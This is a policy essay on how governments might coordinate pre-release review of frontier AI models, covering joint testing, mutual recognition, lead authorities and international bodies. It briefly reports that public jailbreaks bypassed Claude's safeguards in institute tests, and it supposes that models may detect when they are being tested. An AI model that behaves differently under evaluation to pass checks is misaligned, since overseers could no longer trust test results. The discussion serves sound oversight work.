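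The first list of signers, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. It sets no common limit on risk, so a signer could release almost any model without violating it.

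The absence of the United States is less of a problem for information sharing than for the other designs, because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their promises without the US government's help. But an order like the one of June 2026 could still stop them from giving a foreign government access to the model itself.

### Testing together

Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It now has the longer name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run three joint exercises:

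1. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented answers about a text it had been given.
2. In 2025 Singapore led a test of two models with published weights in ten languages, from English to Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. They found that safeguards varied in strength between languages. The AI system that graded the answers also disagreed with the human graders on some of them.
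3. Later that year the members tested AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK on cybersecurity. They studied how to run such tests more than how well the agents did.

These exercises dealt with the basic problem that two laboratories can get different scores for the same model because they word the questions differently or one allows it more attempts. Until institutes can explain such differences, governments have little reason to rely on one another's results. None of the exercises decided whether a developer could release a model.

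The British and American institutes have gone further by agreeing in April 2024 to cooperate. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In both institutes' tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards most of the time. The institutes could only advise, so Anthropic was free to release the model anyway, and it did.

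The o1 tests show why it can help to have two testers. The model solved 45% of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model. The British institute used different challenges and did not find o1 ahead. A single agreed test would have produced only one of these results. If models can also detect when they are being tested, a second set of tests that the developer has never seen is more useful than a second run of the first set.

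Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to joint review than it seems, because the testers used the models through the developers' systems and no government needed a copy of the weights. The tests are harder to share. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain state secrets, and any test loses its value if the questions end up in training data. Governments could share only their findings, but then they couldn't check each other's methods, which was the purpose of the network's exercises.

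Cancer drugs offer a fuller version of joint testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis in May 2019 because companies tend to apply in the United States first, and patients in smaller markets wait. It works like this:

1. A company sends its application to the FDA and, at about the same time, to the agencies of other countries that want to take part. Australia and Canada were the first partners, and Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK joined later.
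2. The agencies discuss the application in joint calls, and the FDA shares its analysis under confidentiality agreements.
3. Each agency decides under its own law and can refuse a drug that the others approve.

In September 2019 the United States, Australia and Canada approved a combination of two drugs for endometrial cancer on the same day. *Project Orbis* (De Claro et al., 2020) reports 60 applications for 16 projects in the first year, with 38 of the applications leading to approvals. The typical application reached the partner agencies 0.6 months after it reached the FDA. The FDA took a median of 4.2 months to approve a drug, and its partners took 4.4.

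Most of the time saved probably came from the earlier applications. The figures don't show whether the agencies made better decisions by talking to each other. All the agencies judged the same clinical trials, and most could see the FDA's analysis, so an error in it could easily have spread. Nobody knows how often a smaller agency would have refused a drug if it had worked alone.

In an AI version of Project Orbis, a developer would give every participating government the same documents and access on the same day. The EU would not have had to negotiate for weeks to see Mythos. A government could refuse the model at home without stopping its release elsewhere. Unlike the drug agencies in Project Orbis, however, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have no power to refuse a product, so their reviews would only be advice.

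### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's test or approval as its own. A developer would apply once, and the other countries would admit the model based on that review. Recognition also protects secrets better than joint testing, because fewer officials see the developer's documents. Ansari lists mutual recognition among the things that no country can build alone.

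Mutual recognition takes a long time to set up because each side has to judge the other's officials. The US and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories but did not put this into practice until 2017. The FDA then assessed the authorities of the EU's 28 member states one by one, and finished in July 2019. The AI Act lets the EU accept foreign bodies as assessors of high-risk systems if it has an agreement with their country, but the Act has no such arrangement for general-purpose models.

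Aviation authorities had relied on each other's findings for decades when the Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested the system. The authority in the country where a plane is designed certifies it, and authorities elsewhere accept most of its findings after a shorter check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month.

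Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor showed it pointing too high, and it made the software more powerful during development. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the final version, and the foreign authorities knew even less about it.

In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. The EU and the UK followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding it. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

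EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and review other parts of the design, and it carried out its own test flights. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, EASA in January 2021, and China in December 2021. EASA also set conditions that the FAA had not. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning and wanted Boeing to develop another source of the data that the faulty sensors had supplied.

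The case can support arguments for and against mutual recognition. Because other countries relied on the FAA's approval, its mistake let a dangerous plane into service in dozens of countries at once. But each country could withdraw its recognition within days, and the groundings abroad put heavy pressure on the FAA. The agreements survived, and EASA now looks more closely at new Boeing designs.

A country could withdraw from an AI agreement just as quickly, but it would gain less. Grounding a plane protects the people who would have flown in it, but blocking a hosted model does not protect a country from attackers who use the model abroad, and published weights cannot be recalled. A dissenting country therefore needs to object before release, when recognizing another country's review gives it the least reason to examine the model itself.

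Like Boeing, which changed its software during development, AI developers constantly change their models. Anthropic gave Fable a new filter within three weeks. An agreement would have to say which changes require a new test. Otherwise, the authorities would soon be recognising tests of outdated versions.

Mutual recognition could also encourage jurisdiction shopping. In the earlier example, four authorities each wrongly clear 20% of dangerous models. If a developer may apply to only one of them and must accept its answer, a dangerous model gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can try the next authority after each refusal, and one approval opens every market, a dangerous model gets through 59% of the time. Governments could prevent this by making any authority's refusal binding in every market, while letting developers appeal if they think the reviewer was wrong.

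For now, other regulators have few American decisions to recognise, because American pre-release tests are voluntary and their results are only advisory. The European Commission could accept an American test report as evidence, but not as an approval.

### Appointing a lead authority

Several countries can agree on a lead authority that decides for all of them. The EU does this for large mergers through the Commission and for privacy through the authority of the country where a company has its main European office. A lead authority for frontier models would prevent the United States and the EU from giving the same developer contradictory orders, as they now could.

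The United States is the obvious candidate to lead joint review of frontier models, since most of the developers are there. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) describes a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a US-led standards body that would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also from July, treats the industry and the administration as close to agreeing on something similar.

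If other countries accepted that body's decisions, it would be a lead authority in practice. Developers would submit only one application. The main danger is that they would also have only one set of officials to persuade. FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. An AI body funded the same way, and hiring from the same few companies, could come to share their view of which risks matter. Ireland's privacy regulator was accused of the same thing when large technology companies settled there.

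The EU's approval of medicines has a safeguard against capture. A committee with a member from each country, not the company, appoints two of its members, from different countries, to lead separate assessments of a new drug. The whole committee then votes, and the Commission makes the final decision. With the invented error rates used earlier, requiring approval from two independent assessors instead of one would reduce the share of dangerous models let through from 20% to 4%, but raise the share of harmless models wrongly refused from 10% to 19%.

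A second assessor would not be enough for other governments to let the United States decide for them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign hospitals and companies without asking their governments, and Britain could not get an exemption. An ally that gave up its own review would want a right to object, as national privacy authorities have in the EU, and guaranteed access to models that pass. The US government has offered neither. A lead authority also needs a body that can overrule it, and the United States and its allies share no court that could.

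### Creating an international body

Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, and fits his comparison of dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks in 2008. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed a safety organisation with his counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he called the need for the board urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

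The Financial Stability Board has no treaty and cannot give its members orders. Central banks and finance ministries use it to agree on standards, review each other's progress, and publish a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. National regulators then make those banks hold more capital. A similar AI board could name the models that need the closest scrutiny and leave enforcement to national authorities. A dissenting country could ignore the board, though this would somewhat damage its reputation. The board's powers would be limited, but governments could set it up quickly, and it would give host states a say in which dangers it considers.

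At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about accidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

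Guterres said in July that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). This is true of planes, and of hosted models as long as the developer runs them. But when a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards.

Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU is also renewing its push for a global pact, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Von der Leyen expects talks with Congress to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

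These proposals say little about what would happen to a country that refused to join or broke the rules. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, have an answer, which they call jurisdictional certification:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has laws that meet the standards and enforces them. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
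3. Each certified country licenses its own developers.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to such countries.

Under the proposal, a developer would deal only with its own government, and inspectors from abroad would examine the regulators. A country that disagreed with a standard could stay out, but it would lose the trade. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

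Something like this already works in finance and aviation. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation authorities. It downgraded Mexico's in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. The FAA runs this programme alone, so a single large market could start certifying countries before any international organisation exists to do so.

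Certification is the only one of these designs that deals directly with the most permissive country. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit worldwide and would save $2 billion a year by moving to a country without rules. If certified countries then shut out its products, moving would pay only if those countries accounted for less than a fifth of its profit. Lax rules would therefore attract few developers.

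The threat of an import ban is much weaker in two cases. The first is a developer that gives its weights away. It earns little from exports, so a ban costs it little, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer abroad used an uncertified model to design a car part. Restricting chip exports works better there, because a developer needs chips to train the model. The second and harder case is a large country that refuses to join. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to ban most of the best models in the world, including those their own hospitals and security teams use. They complained bitterly about losing two of them for less than three weeks, so the threat would not be believable.

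*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a coalition that also relies on trade but starts from political values. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to countries outside the coalition. They would coordinate their safety rules so that developers could meet compatible standards across the coalition and regulators could learn from each other. Each country would have outside experts test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Its government could block a model that failed.

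Each member of Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a member could still approve a model that the others refused. On safety, the coalition would be closer to joint testing than to an international body. Countries that are not democracies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country's political system would not matter as long as the country regulated its developers.

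The coalition would also suit Anthropic commercially, since denying chips to China weakens Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it will make the plan harder for Beijing to accept, and also for Guterres, who said in Shanghai in July that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). Poorer countries are worried about access to computing power. They asked for shared pools of it at the Barbados summit, and a rule that withholds chips until a country has a competent regulator would keep many of them waiting.

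### Whether the United States and China would join

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, considers binding coordination close to impossible for now. It argues that the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and so has no reason to let a treaty do it, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. The UN works by consensus, which tends to produce the weakest text everybody can sign.

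Events in 2026 mostly support the point about the United States. In September, Canada and about 20 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the American government rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). France did not sign that appeal either, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, although it launched its own seven weeks later. President Trump preferred an agreement with company executives that relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). But his administration shut down a model in June and asked OpenAI to hold one back, so it accepts control but objects to sharing it.

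The Chinese objection applies more to some designs than to others. Testers can examine a hosted model without seeing its weights, and certification would send inspectors to a ministry, not to a developer's servers. Chinese officials already test AI services before launch, so China has a procedure that others could assess. Inspectors would still have to examine individual cases to check whether officials enforce their rules, and either Beijing or Washington might refuse that too.

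Chatham House expects that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. After the 737 MAX crashes, however, authorities trusted each other less, and EASA and China assessed the plane for themselves. Within a month of the second crash, the FAA had also set up a joint review of how it had certified the plane. Experts from nine other authorities took part, including those of China, the EU and Indonesia, and in October 2019 they reported that the FAA had not properly understood Boeing's software. The FAA could assemble them so quickly because these authorities had worked together for decades, whereas AI regulators have had about two years to build such ties.
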